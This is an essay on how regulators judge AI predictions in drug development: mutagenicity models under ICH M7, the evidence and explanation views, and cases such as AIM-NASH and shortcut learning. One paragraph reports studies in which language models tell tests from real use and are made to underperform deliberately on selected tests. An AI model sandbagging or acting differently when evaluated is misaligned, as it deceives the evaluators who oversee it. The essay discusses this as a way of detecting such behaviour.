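After a false alarm, the sponsor has to run an Ames test or do some extra purification. A miss is more serious because an impurity that both models predict is not mutagenic can reach 1 milligram a day before the guideline suggests further genetic tests. That is more than 600 times the daily limit for lifetime exposure to a mutagen.

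### The five principles, and why the last is conditional

Sponsors may use any pair of models that follows five principles agreed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD (2004) wants a model to come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact experimental result that it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions can be reliable;
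4. suitable measures of how well it fits the data behind it, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals;
5. "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

A mechanistic interpretation connects the features a model uses with the biology of the endpoint. If a model gives weight to a certain fragment, for example, chemists may know how that fragment attacks DNA. The two meanings of "mechanism" overlap here, because the basis for a model's prediction can also be the way the chemical causes harm. The OECD made the principle conditional because a mechanistic interpretation is not always scientifically possible and because some models allow several. Developers have to consider whether a connection exists and document what they find, but a regulator need not reject a model that lacks one, since it may still be useful.

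The condition "if possible" matters less for mutagenic impurities because their chemistry is familiar. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control* (2023) restates the fifth principle without those words and includes the question of whether there is enough information, such as the specific features a model uses, to judge mechanistic relevance.

Experience with the principles showed that a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four requirements for each prediction. The input must be correct, the chemical must lie within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose. For example, a predicted solubility of 0.09 milligrams per litre is no use if it is very uncertain and the decision depends on whether the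 true value is above or below 0.10.

Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, an assessor judges a prediction's reliability by checking whether it can be reproduced, how the model performs overall and on similar chemicals, how well the training data cover the chemical in question, whether the mechanism and metabolism make sense, and whether other information agrees. The assessor rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high and gives more weight to the critical ones. A plausible mechanism supports a prediction but isn't required. The framework also allows some trade secrecy, since assessors who can run the software themselves may decide that they don't need the full algorithm for some purposes. The second edition provides a form for results that combine several predictions, as those under ICH M7 do.

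### One impurity, from alert to conclusion

For a workshop in 2019, toxicologists received 20 compounds chosen because the models would probably struggle with them. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020) describe their reviews in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*. They work for Lhasa Limited, which makes the two programs they used, the rule-based Derek Nexus and the statistical Sarah Nexus. One compound was an aromatic amide, a ring-shaped molecule that carries a bromine atom and an acid group. Laid out as a record for a reviewer, their assessment looks like this:

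| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Would this compound be positive in the Ames test? |
| Rule-based prediction | Positive (Derek Nexus, version 6.0.1) |
| Alert | "Aromatic amine or amide." The amide can turn into an amine and then into a reactive ion that causes mutations. Amines whose rings carry groups that draw electrons away moderately or strongly are an exception. |
| Statistical prediction | Negative (Sarah Nexus, version 3.0.0), with a confidence score of 40 per cent. Predictions with that score should be right about 70 per cent of the time. The program also clears the amine, with a score of 31 per cent. |
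| Applicability domain | Sarah Nexus gave a verdict and did not mark the compound as outside its domain. |
| Similar tested compounds | 4-bromoaniline and 3-aminobenzoic acid, both negative in several strains |
| Expert's reasoning | The compound narrowly misses the exception, and its bromine may reduce activity. Any harm would come from the amine, and the two closest tested amines are harmless, so the alert does not apply. |
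| Conclusion | Class 5 |

The real Ames test was negative, so the experts were right. The two tested compounds make a strong comparison because together they have every group on the amine's ring, in the same positions. A second toxicologist could look up both results, question the chemistry or rerun the programs, even though the record doesn't describe Sarah Nexus's internal calculations.

The same workshop included a compound for which the statistical model made a wrong prediction with fairly high confidence. Sarah Nexus predicted a negative Ames test with a score of 58 per cent, which should correspond to about 75 per cent accuracy. Derek Nexus reported evidence for and against mutagenicity for a fragment called an N-methylol, which probably damages DNA by releasing formaldehyde. The experts saw that the Sarah Nexus prediction was based on other parts of the molecule and that the model's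 training examples contained no N-methylols. They overruled the prediction, and the Ames test was positive. This case supports the explanation view, since the reviewers caught the error by looking at what the model had used. But the list of training examples, which is evidence about the data and doesn't explain the computation, might have been enough by itself.

Knowing the chemistry can also reveal a faulty experiment. Three of the workshop compounds were carboxylic acid halides, which react with a common laboratory solvent to form mutagenic products. A positive Ames test may therefore come from those products rather than from the compound itself. Foster and colleagues left these compounds unclassified.

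### When a model has no answer

Among drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18 per cent of the impurities had an out-of-domain result, meaning that their chemistry fell outside what the model covers, according to Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*. Sponsors resolved 70 per cent of these results using expert knowledge and 6 per cent using another model. They tested or limited the impurity in 21 per cent of cases and did nothing more in the remaining 3 per cent.

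According to the European Medicines Agency document, a mutagen is unlikely to fall outside a model's domain because chemists understand DNA reactivity well, but the document still requires a further assessment. Foster and colleagues report a counterexample, a workshop compound containing a fluorine-bearing group that was new to both programs. Derek Nexus predicted that the compound was not mutagenic, with a warning, and Sarah Nexus gave no prediction. The experts had no data on similar compounds either, but they knew that chemists use this one because it is reactive. They put it in class 3, and it was later found to be mutagenic.

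### How often the predictions are right

The largest test of these models took place between 2014 and 2017. Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences gave software developers the structures of 12,140 chemicals and withheld the Ames results until the developers had submitted their predictions. Honma reports that in the last of three rounds the 17 tools identified an average of 57 per cent of the mutagens (range 32 to 68 per cent) and correctly classified 80 per cent of the other chemicals as non-mutagenic. Results depend on the chemicals tested. Among strong mutagens from the same project, the rule-based tools identified 75 per cent on average and the statistical ones 69 per cent, according to *Chemical rules for optimization of chemical mutagenicity via matched molecular pairs analysis*.

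Honma points out that the models' overall accuracy, close to 80 per cent, nearly matches the repeatability of the Ames test, since laboratories testing the same chemical agree only about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors must be errors in the test results. But the overall accuracy figure makes the models look better than they are, because about 86 per cent of the chemicals were harmless.

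ICH M7 relies on two models, and Amberg and colleagues measured how well such pairs perform. They collected predictions for 15,886 chemicals from company files, most of them new to the models. About 17 per cent of the chemicals were mutagenic. Of those that both models predicted to be mutagenic, about 60 per cent were, compared with about 8 per cent of those that both predicted to be non-mutagenic. Two negative predictions therefore roughly halve the risk, which is weaker evidence than the invented model A provided for compound X. Regulators still accept two negative predictions as sufficient, which they can defend because impurities are present in small amounts and are often impractical to test. But a reader who saw only "no mutagenic concern" would probably expect the risk to be lower than 8 per cent.

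Expert review changes few clear predictions but usually resolves indeterminate ones. Amberg and colleagues report that the FDA's drug centre examined predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017, and its experts agreed with the models' combined result 87 per cent of the time. They changed 2.1 per cent of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2 per cent of the positive ones to negative. They changed 61 per cent of the indeterminate predictions to negative and 11 per cent to positive.

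Those figures don't show whether the changes were correct. The workshop gives some indication, but its sample was small and deliberately difficult. Three of the 20 compounds were the acid halides. On the other 17, the combined predictions were right 5 times and the experts 11 times, though the experts missed two mutagens.

Software updates are a smaller worry. Developers release new versions about once a year, and *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* found that fewer than 5 per cent of predictions changed from negative to positive over four to eight years. Sponsors should still rerun their predictions before they first apply for approval.

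### What carries over to newer models

ICH M7 does not exclude deep learning. The statistical model in the pair already relies on machine learning, and some commercial tools contain neural networks. Honma's institute trained a deep network on 16,651 chemicals, and it detected 55 per cent of mutagens, a similar share to the older tools. In *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, Uesawa (2024) re-analysed 109 models from two rounds of the Japanese project and found that the best ones combined several methods, including deep learning.

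Unfamiliar molecules remain difficult to predict. Umansky and colleagues report that entrants in the second project, from 2020 to 2022, detected only 46 per cent of mutagens on average. They also cite later results for DeepAmes, a deep-learning model from the FDA, which detected 87 per cent. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 52 per cent, which implies that it correctly identified only about 17 per cent of harmless chemicals. Their own network, AmesNet, detected 72 per cent of mutagens with a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, but they scored it strain by strain, so the 72 per cent is not directly comparable with the entrants' 46 per cent.

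Umansky and colleagues propose AmesNet as the statistical model in an ICH M7 pair. They have not disclosed how their software cleans up chemical structures and converts them for the network, so a reviewer would need a working copy to reproduce a prediction. The rule-based model would still provide a chemical reason for any alert, and a toxicologist could still compare the impurity with similar compounds that have been tested. An opaque model can be acceptable under ICH M7 because the decision never rests on it alone.

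The sponsor of compound X could use the same form of record. It could state the endpoint and the software version, show the closest compounds with known effects on the liver, say whether X lies within the model's domain, add a prediction from a second model of a different type, and have a toxicologist sign the reasoning. None of this requires a full mechanistic explanation.

The reasons for accepting a prediction of DNA damage apply much less well to liver injury. The Ames test gives a yes or no under a standard protocol, whereas liver injury varies with the dose and the patient. Toxicologists have one broad theory of how chemicals damage DNA and results for more than 10,000 compounds to test it on. Anyone who doubts a prediction for an impurity can settle the question with an Ames test, if there is enough material. The decisive test of compound X's effect on the human liver is the trial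 in which the sponsor wants to reduce monitoring. Patients would also take compound X at full dose, whereas they take impurities only in traces. Regulators accept predictions for a new drug's impurities but still expect a real Ames test on the drug itself.

A general language model fits the OECD principles badly. It has no single endpoint, and users cannot define its applicability domain without knowing its training text. It could still help with expert review. If a language model had drafted the reasoning about the aromatic amide, a toxicologist could have looked up the two comparison compounds and, if in doubt, ordered an Ames test. The paragraph about compound X's liver safety would also contain things to look up, but no laboratory test could settle whether its conclusion was right.

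## The case for evidence and stated uncertainty without explaining the model

A toxicologist who doubts a prediction about an impurity can order an Ames test, and the test result overrides the models' prediction. People who hold the evidence view want regulators to treat AI similarly where possible, by relying on tests of the output or of the model that produced it.

### The argument

An agency approves a drug because it expects patients who take it to do better than they otherwise would, at an acceptable risk. A randomised trial tests that expectation by letting chance decide who receives the drug and who receives a placebo, so apart from luck the two groups should differ only in their treatment. If the patients on the drug do better by more than luck could plausibly explain, the trial supports the drug equally well whether the molecule came from a chemist, a neural network or an accident.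 Medicine also already relies on treatments and experts whose workings nobody fully understands. An explanation of the model therefore can't be a necessary condition for relying on what it produced.

This conclusion allows for explanations that help, and it still requires testing. The strength of the argument depends on what the sponsor tests. If AI proposes a molecule and full trials follow, the argument is strong because the trials measure what the agency cares about. But when the sponsor of compound X asks for lighter liver monitoring, it can only test the model on other compounds, so the argument depends on how closely those compounds resemble X.

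### Treatments and experts that nobody can fully explain

Metformin is one of many drugs that worked before anyone knew how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood.

Opponents of a general explanation requirement also point to persuasive explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. They had more cancer and more deaths than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

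These cases show that a plausible explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and it took a trial to find this out. A reviewer who reads a fluent account of why the liver model cleared compound X could make the same mistake. However, the cases concern explanations of biology rather than of a model's computation, so they don't show that explaining a model is useless.

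*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human experts. Surgeons don't need a theory of how their own brains work to get a licence. They need training, examinations and supervised practice, and afterwards other people monitor their results, can sue them for negligence and can take the licence away. The paper cites earlier work by Zerilli and colleagues, who argued that people sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. On this double-standard argument, if a hospital may rely on a surgeon's judgement without a mechanistic account of it, a regulator needs a special reason to insist on one for a model.

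Surgeons differ from models in ways that might justify demanding more explanation of models. Examiners ask trainee surgeons to explain diseases and treatments, and a colleague can question a surgeon about a strange decision, though the answer may be a rationalisation. A surgeon's mistakes also affect only that surgeon's patients, while a faulty model makes the same mistake wherever anyone uses it. Konrad and colleagues accept that examinations test knowledge of mechanisms, but reply that the licence covers performance in a defined role, not the mental process behind each decision. Their comparison also depends on the oversight surgeons face, since few people would accept a surgeon's opacity without monitoring and the threat of losing the licence.

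### Six conditions in place of an explanation

Konrad and colleagues regard knowledge of a model's internals as useful evidence. The fallacy named in their title is making that knowledge the deciding condition for using the model. They mention a clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues in which a model gave bad answers even though researchers could detect information about hazards inside it. The gap between detecting that information and seeing it reflected in the output was 53 points.

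Instead of an explanation of the model, they propose six conditions, each addressing a way AI goes wrong in use. The right-hand column shows how each condition applies to compound X.

| Condition | Problem | What it could mean for compound X |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to a stated use | A model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one | The sponsor uses the model only for molecules like those in its tests |
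| Independently checkable | Developers may report their own results selectively | Reviewers run the model on compounds that they choose |
| Monitored | Performance can change after release | The sponsor compares the predictions with liver results from each later trial |
| Accountable | Someone has to answer for harm | The sponsor answers for the prediction even if a software firm supplied the model |
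| Contestable | People affected by a decision notice errors that evaluators miss | A trial doctor who suspects liver injury can order full monitoring |
| Revocable | New evidence should change the decision | A set number of liver injuries brings back full monitoring for everyone |

An experiment with consultants, cited by Konrad and colleagues, shows most clearly why a stated use is needed. AI improved the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the system's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't.

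An assessor gives each condition a 1 if it is present and properly documented, and a 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the sponsor of compound X met every condition except monitoring, the average would be 0.83, but verification coverage (VC) would be 0 and the regulator should refuse the use. Neither a strong test result nor a strong explanation could make up for the missing monitoring. A VC of 1 only allows the regulator to consider the use.

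The rule is good for finding a missing safeguard, but it gives little information about the model's accuracy. A liver model that the sponsor tested on 20 compounds and one tested on 2,000 might both get a 1 for being checkable. A reviewer would still need the performance figures and their confidence intervals.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, such as those done by a proof-checking program, from empirical checks, such as clinical trials. When a formal check is available, an explanation of the model hardly matters.

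On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

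Nobody had to follow every line of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or know how Claude came up with it, to know that the hypothesis is true. Lean, the program that checked the proof, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from what the proof has already established, so a false step would have made the check fail. People did have to confirm that the formal statement was really the Riemann hypothesis and trust Lean itself. Mathematicians may still want a shorter proof that helps them see why the hypothesis is true.

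A computer can check a mathematical proof because the axioms settle what follows, but nobody has a complete list of the rules by which a human liver handles a new molecule. Patients also differ in their genes, illnesses, diets and other medicines. The claim that compound X will not injure the liver is about people who have not yet taken it, and the evidence can only come from a sample of other people, animals or compounds. A computer could confirm that the sponsor did its statistics correctly, but not that the next patient will resemble the sample. Some probability of error always remains, so the evidence view has to include an honest statement of uncertainty.

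### Which uncertainty a test should settle

If certainty is unavailable, regulators have to decide how much testing is enough. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, suggest in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026) that the FDA should name the uncertainty that each major piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. Under their proposal, the agency would accept a validated model, a laboratory analysis or a small targeted study if it could resolve the uncertainty, and would insist on a randomised trial if nothing else could.

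Their easy case is a biosimilar, a near copy of a complex biological medicine. Trials have already shown that the original works in patients. The copy might still differ in a way that matters, but laboratories can now compare the two in great detail. If they match in structure, function and behaviour in the body, another trial of effectiveness may add little.

Their hard case is a first-in-class Alzheimer's drug, aimed at a target nobody has tested in people. A model may be highly confident about the target, and the biology may look convincing, but only a trial in patients can show whether acting on that target changes the course of the disease. Explaining the model would not help much, because reviewers might learn exactly why the network favoured the target and still not know whether patients' memory would decline more slowly.

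Compound X falls between these cases, and the principle gives the evidence view less support here. The main uncertainty is whether the model's record on familiar molecules carries over to a new one. Testing the model on more compounds of the right kind would reduce this uncertainty, but so might an account of which chemical features the model relies on, especially if similar compounds are scarce. Even Epstein and Niazi, who do not ask for a full mechanistic explanation, want reviewers to see a model's training data, assumptions and ways of failing as well as its score.

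### A liver-biopsy tool that two agencies accepted

Regulators have already applied this reasoning to a model used to measure the results of drug trials. MASH is a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. In trials of drugs for MASH, pathologists examine liver samples and grade fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, "ballooning" (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2 and scarring from 0 to 4. Researchers use these grades to decide who can join a trial and whether the drug has worked, but experts often disagree about them.

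AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, grades digital images of the samples. (NASH is the old name for MASH.) The EMA's medicines committee endorsed it in February 2025, in what the EMA called its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. The FDA (2025) qualified it that December as its first AI drug development tool, almost six years after first meeting with PathAI about it.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how the tool works. One group of neural networks, trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, labels each pixel of an image, for example as fat or scar tissue. A second group, trained on grades given by ten liver pathologists, turns the resulting map into grades. A pathologist then reviews the result.

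The main study used 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Panels of expert pathologists set the reference grade for each case. PathAI then measured how well other pathologists agreed with the panels, with and without the tool, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the grades ÷ average gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two sets of grades agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. If the grades differ by 0.4 on average and chance would make them differ by 1, kappa is 0.6. PathAI had to show that kappa for pathologists using the tool was no more than 0.1 below kappa for pathologists working alone.

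| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool passed on all four features and clearly helped with the two that pathologists disagree on most. It was also more consistent than pathologists. When three sites scanned the same slides, its grades matched 85 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of pathologists agreed 45 to 70 per cent of the time.

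The EMA's questions were mostly about evidence. The first ones in PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) concern the exact context of use, later changes to the software, grades that were rare in the training data, and slides with missing results. For example, only 3.6 per cent of the scarring images used for training came from livers with no scarring. To account for the missing results, PathAI repeated its analysis under assumptions that favoured the tool and others that counted against it. The tool still passed, except on fat in a smaller study, where it narrowly failed under the harshest assumptions.

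The EMA received the model's architecture and training history, but the closest thing to an explanation of individual results was a set of coloured overlays showing where the networks had detected each feature. The overlays show the map that the grading networks work from, but not how those networks turn it into a grade. PathAI tested the overlays on 160 image frames per feature. For ballooning, three pathologists judged that the overlays captured the feature well enough 87 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 83 to 91 per cent. The lower end had to exceed 85 per cent, so the overlays missed their target. The EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed but accepted the tool, partly because a pathologist also reads each slide.

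The pathologist's review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Under the workflow the EMA accepted, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one grade still signs off its result, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only when the gap is two grades. In the main study, pathologists differed by one grade in 15 to 22 per cent of cases and by two in fewer than 2 per cent. The tool alone agreed with the panels almost as well as it did when a pathologist reviewed its results.

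The two agencies gave the tool different amounts of responsibility. The EMA allows one central pathologist to use it in place of the usual panel. In the United States, it is used alongside the two pathologists and the tie-breaker who already read the slides, without replacing any of them, according to *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*. Under the FDA's draft guidance, this keeps the model's influence lower. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes the US qualification as covering patient selection and the measurement of results for accelerated approval, which is early approval based on a sign that the drug is likely to help.

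AIM-NASH is a good precedent for the evidence view, but it was tested against the opinion of other pathologists, whereas Epstein and Niazi want models that support approval to be tested against what happens to patients. The difference can affect a verdict on a drug. When PathAI re-graded a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool's readings showed a statistically significant benefit that the original readings had not. In a trial of semaglutide, the tool made the lower doses look less effective. The EMA took the changes in both directions as a sign that the tool did not systematically favour drugs. That is reasonable, but the changes don't show which readings better predicted who would develop cirrhosis.

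The tool also placed more patients in the middle stages of scarring than pathologists did. The EMA could not tell whether some of the tool's errors on individual stages were due to chance or to a consistent fault. More cases could settle this, but so might a better explanation of what the grading networks respond to.

### What tests miss

A test shows how a model performs only under the conditions tested. Regulators usually respond by restricting use to those conditions, which is why the EMA limited AIM-NASH to images from one model of scanner. But a regulator can restrict only the conditions that someone has thought of. If a model relies on an accidental feature of its training data that the test data shares, the restriction will not account for it.

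Trials also miss rare harms. If none of *n* participants has a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If 3,000 people take compound X in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million later patients. Supporters of the evidence view can reply that this is true of every new drug, and that explaining the model which proposed the molecule would not reveal the harm either. This reply is weaker when a model's prediction is the reason for lighter monitoring, because doctors may then also miss milder injuries that could have been an early sign of the harm.

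The same arithmetic applies to testing the model. If it catches all 100 harmful compounds in a test, it could still miss about 3 per cent of such compounds in future.

Monitoring after approval should catch some of what earlier tests miss, but it is often limited. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, in which only 62 of the device documents (9.0 per cent) included a prospective study to monitor the device after it went on sale. The review covered devices, not medicines, and a company may monitor a product without saying so in these documents. Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who defends opaque models by pointing to the safeguards around them. Konrad and colleagues accept that a device without adequate monitoring would fail under their rule. The evidence view, if applied strictly, would therefore block many products that regulators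 now allow.

AIM-NASH has a monitoring plan, but the EMA warned that such models can perform worse as patients, scanners and procedures change, and that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this. The agency also has no procedure for amending a qualification. For now, each company that uses the tool has to use its own drug application to report the tool's performance and any changes.

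Test results may also mislead if a model can recognise that it is being tested. In a 2025 study cited by Konrad and colleagues, Needham and colleagues measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Other researchers have trained or prompted language models to do badly on selected tests deliberately. A small network that predicts liver injury is unlikely to behave like this, but a language model that analyses trial data might, and its test results would then be a poor guide to its performance in real use. Konrad and colleagues agree that inspecting a model's internals is probably the most direct way to detect a hidden aim, but they would require this only where no other evidence is as reliable.

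## The case for requiring explanation

Supporters of requiring explanation think that test results are not enough for a reviewer, because a model can get right answers in a test in a way that produces wrong ones later. They also want explanations to help judge whether a result extends to new patients or molecules, to find ideas worth testing, and to let people dispute a decision. These aims don't all require the same kind of explanation, and some of the best-known examples concern the biology of a drug or disease rather than how a model works.

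### Right for the wrong reason

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

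The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a doctor who followed the rule and kept them out of hospital would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

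The researchers were sure that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and been rated as safe. The project therefore used logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

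Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25 per cent would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk matches the hospital's records and those of any other hospital that treats asthma patients the same way. A larger test set would only make the 5 per cent estimate more precise, when the risk of sending patients home is 25 per cent. This is more troubling for the evidence view than a model that fails on new data, because testing would catch that failure.

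Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on records of 9,847 patients from the same project. It adds up separate contributions to the risk:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can inspect each *f* for a single feature as a graph and each *f* for a pair of features as a small heat map. The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could delete or redraw that term. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

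A supporter of the evidence view can answer that a careful reviewer would have objected without inspecting any model, because the data came from patients who had received hospital care and the proposed use was to decide who should receive it. The FDA's draft guidance already tells sponsors to avoid such a mismatch between data and context of use. The answer is sound, but the objection applies to every patient in the data, so the reviewer would have to reject all such models or accept an unknown number of dangerous errors. The readable rule, by contrast, identified a group of patients at risk.

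The asthma case is a limited precedent, though. People recognised the rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. The later model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treated older patients differently or the jump was an artefact. A toxicologist who learns that the liver model lowers its estimate for molecules with a certain ring might be just as unsure how to interpret that. No one explained the neural network itself. The warning came from a different model trained on the same data, so the case fits the EMA's demand for an interpretable alternative better than it does a demand for a full mechanistic explanation.

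### Hospital markers and missing proteins

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported that AI could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way several of these groups had. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore tell positive images from negative ones by any systematic difference between the two sources, instead of by signs of the disease. They did well on unseen images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

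Heat maps showed part of the reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows someone had added, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the maps by swapping the letter markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. This experiment is much better evidence than the heat maps because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

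Tests on the Spanish images had already revealed the failure before anyone made a heat map, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that such tests can miss shortcuts that also work in other hospitals. Their networks used the patient's position in the image, for example, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. A model can therefore pass an outside test partly by detecting something other than disease. The researchers conclude that explanation should be a precondition for clinical use. Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of the faulty models was installed in several hospitals, though it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

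Other researchers look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for a particular nuisance, such as image sharpness. If a program can separate positive from negative images by sharpness, a diagnostic model could do so too. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A regulator could ask for this check without requiring an explanation of the model. However, the check would find only nuisances that someone had thought of, while a heat map can highlight the letter markers even if nobody suspected them.

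The problem continued after the pandemic. It affects other diseases and other types of network, and more data do not necessarily fix it, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. It also occurs in drug discovery, where some networks predict how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Several had excellent scores on a standard benchmark, but Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that many benchmark cases closely resembled cases in the training data. When they removed the overlap and retrained leading models, the scores fell substantially. Some models had scored about as well with the protein deleted from the input, so their scores could hardly reflect how the molecule and the protein fit together.

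A reviewer with a working copy of the model could delete the protein and rerun the model in an afternoon. This tests what the model relies on, and someone who looked only at the benchmark score would have had no reason to do it. Much of what supporters of the explanation view want from these cases is experiments that remove or exchange the model's inputs. Supporters of the evidence view can accept the results as further evidence, so the two sides are closer here than they tend to suggest.

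### Extending a result to untested cases

Knowing why a pattern holds helps people work out where it might stop holding. Suppose the liver model's test set contains no molecule with compound X's central ring, so its performance figures are weak evidence about X. If the sponsor can show that the model cleared X because molecules of this type rarely break down into reactive products, a toxicologist can ask whether that also holds for molecules with the new ring. If the model cleared X based on its size and solubility, the toxicologist learns that the prediction took no account of the ring.

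Regulators already reason in this way about drugs. The clearest example is very rare genetic diseases, where there may be too few patients for a randomised trial. In 2025, doctors gave Baby KJ, an infant with a severe inherited enzyme deficiency, a gene-editing therapy made for the child's mutation. BioSpace's *FDA's Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* gives this case as the model for a new FDA approach. Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then head of the agency, proposed the approach in November 2025 as the "Plausible Mechanism Pathway", according to King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*.

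The FDA issued draft guidance in February 2026. Under its main criteria, a sponsor should:

- identify the abnormality that causes the disease;
- show that the therapy acts on this cause or on the biological pathway closest to it;
- use good data on what happens to untreated patients;
- confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target;
- for traditional approval, show an improvement in patients' outcomes, in the course of the disease or in a biomarker known to predict benefit.

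A well-supported mechanism can then extend an approval to people nobody has studied. Patients may have different mutations in the same gene, and a sponsor can make a version of the therapy for each mutation. If a trial covers some of these versions, the FDA may accept the mechanism as support for adding versions for mutations the trial did not include. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* reports that the agency issued a second draft guidance in October 2026, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, which also covers developing several versions under one application for human testing.

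The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft from June, sometimes allows a sponsor to rely on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence. For serious or rare diseases, that evidence may be about mechanism, provided that the disease is well understood and the sponsor shows that the drug directly targets its main cause. The draft's reasoning is that a drug is less likely to work when the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood, so a single trial at the usual threshold may leave too high a risk of a false positive.

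The effect is easy to calculate. The chance that a drug works, given a positive trial, is:

P(works | positive trial) = (prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × α]

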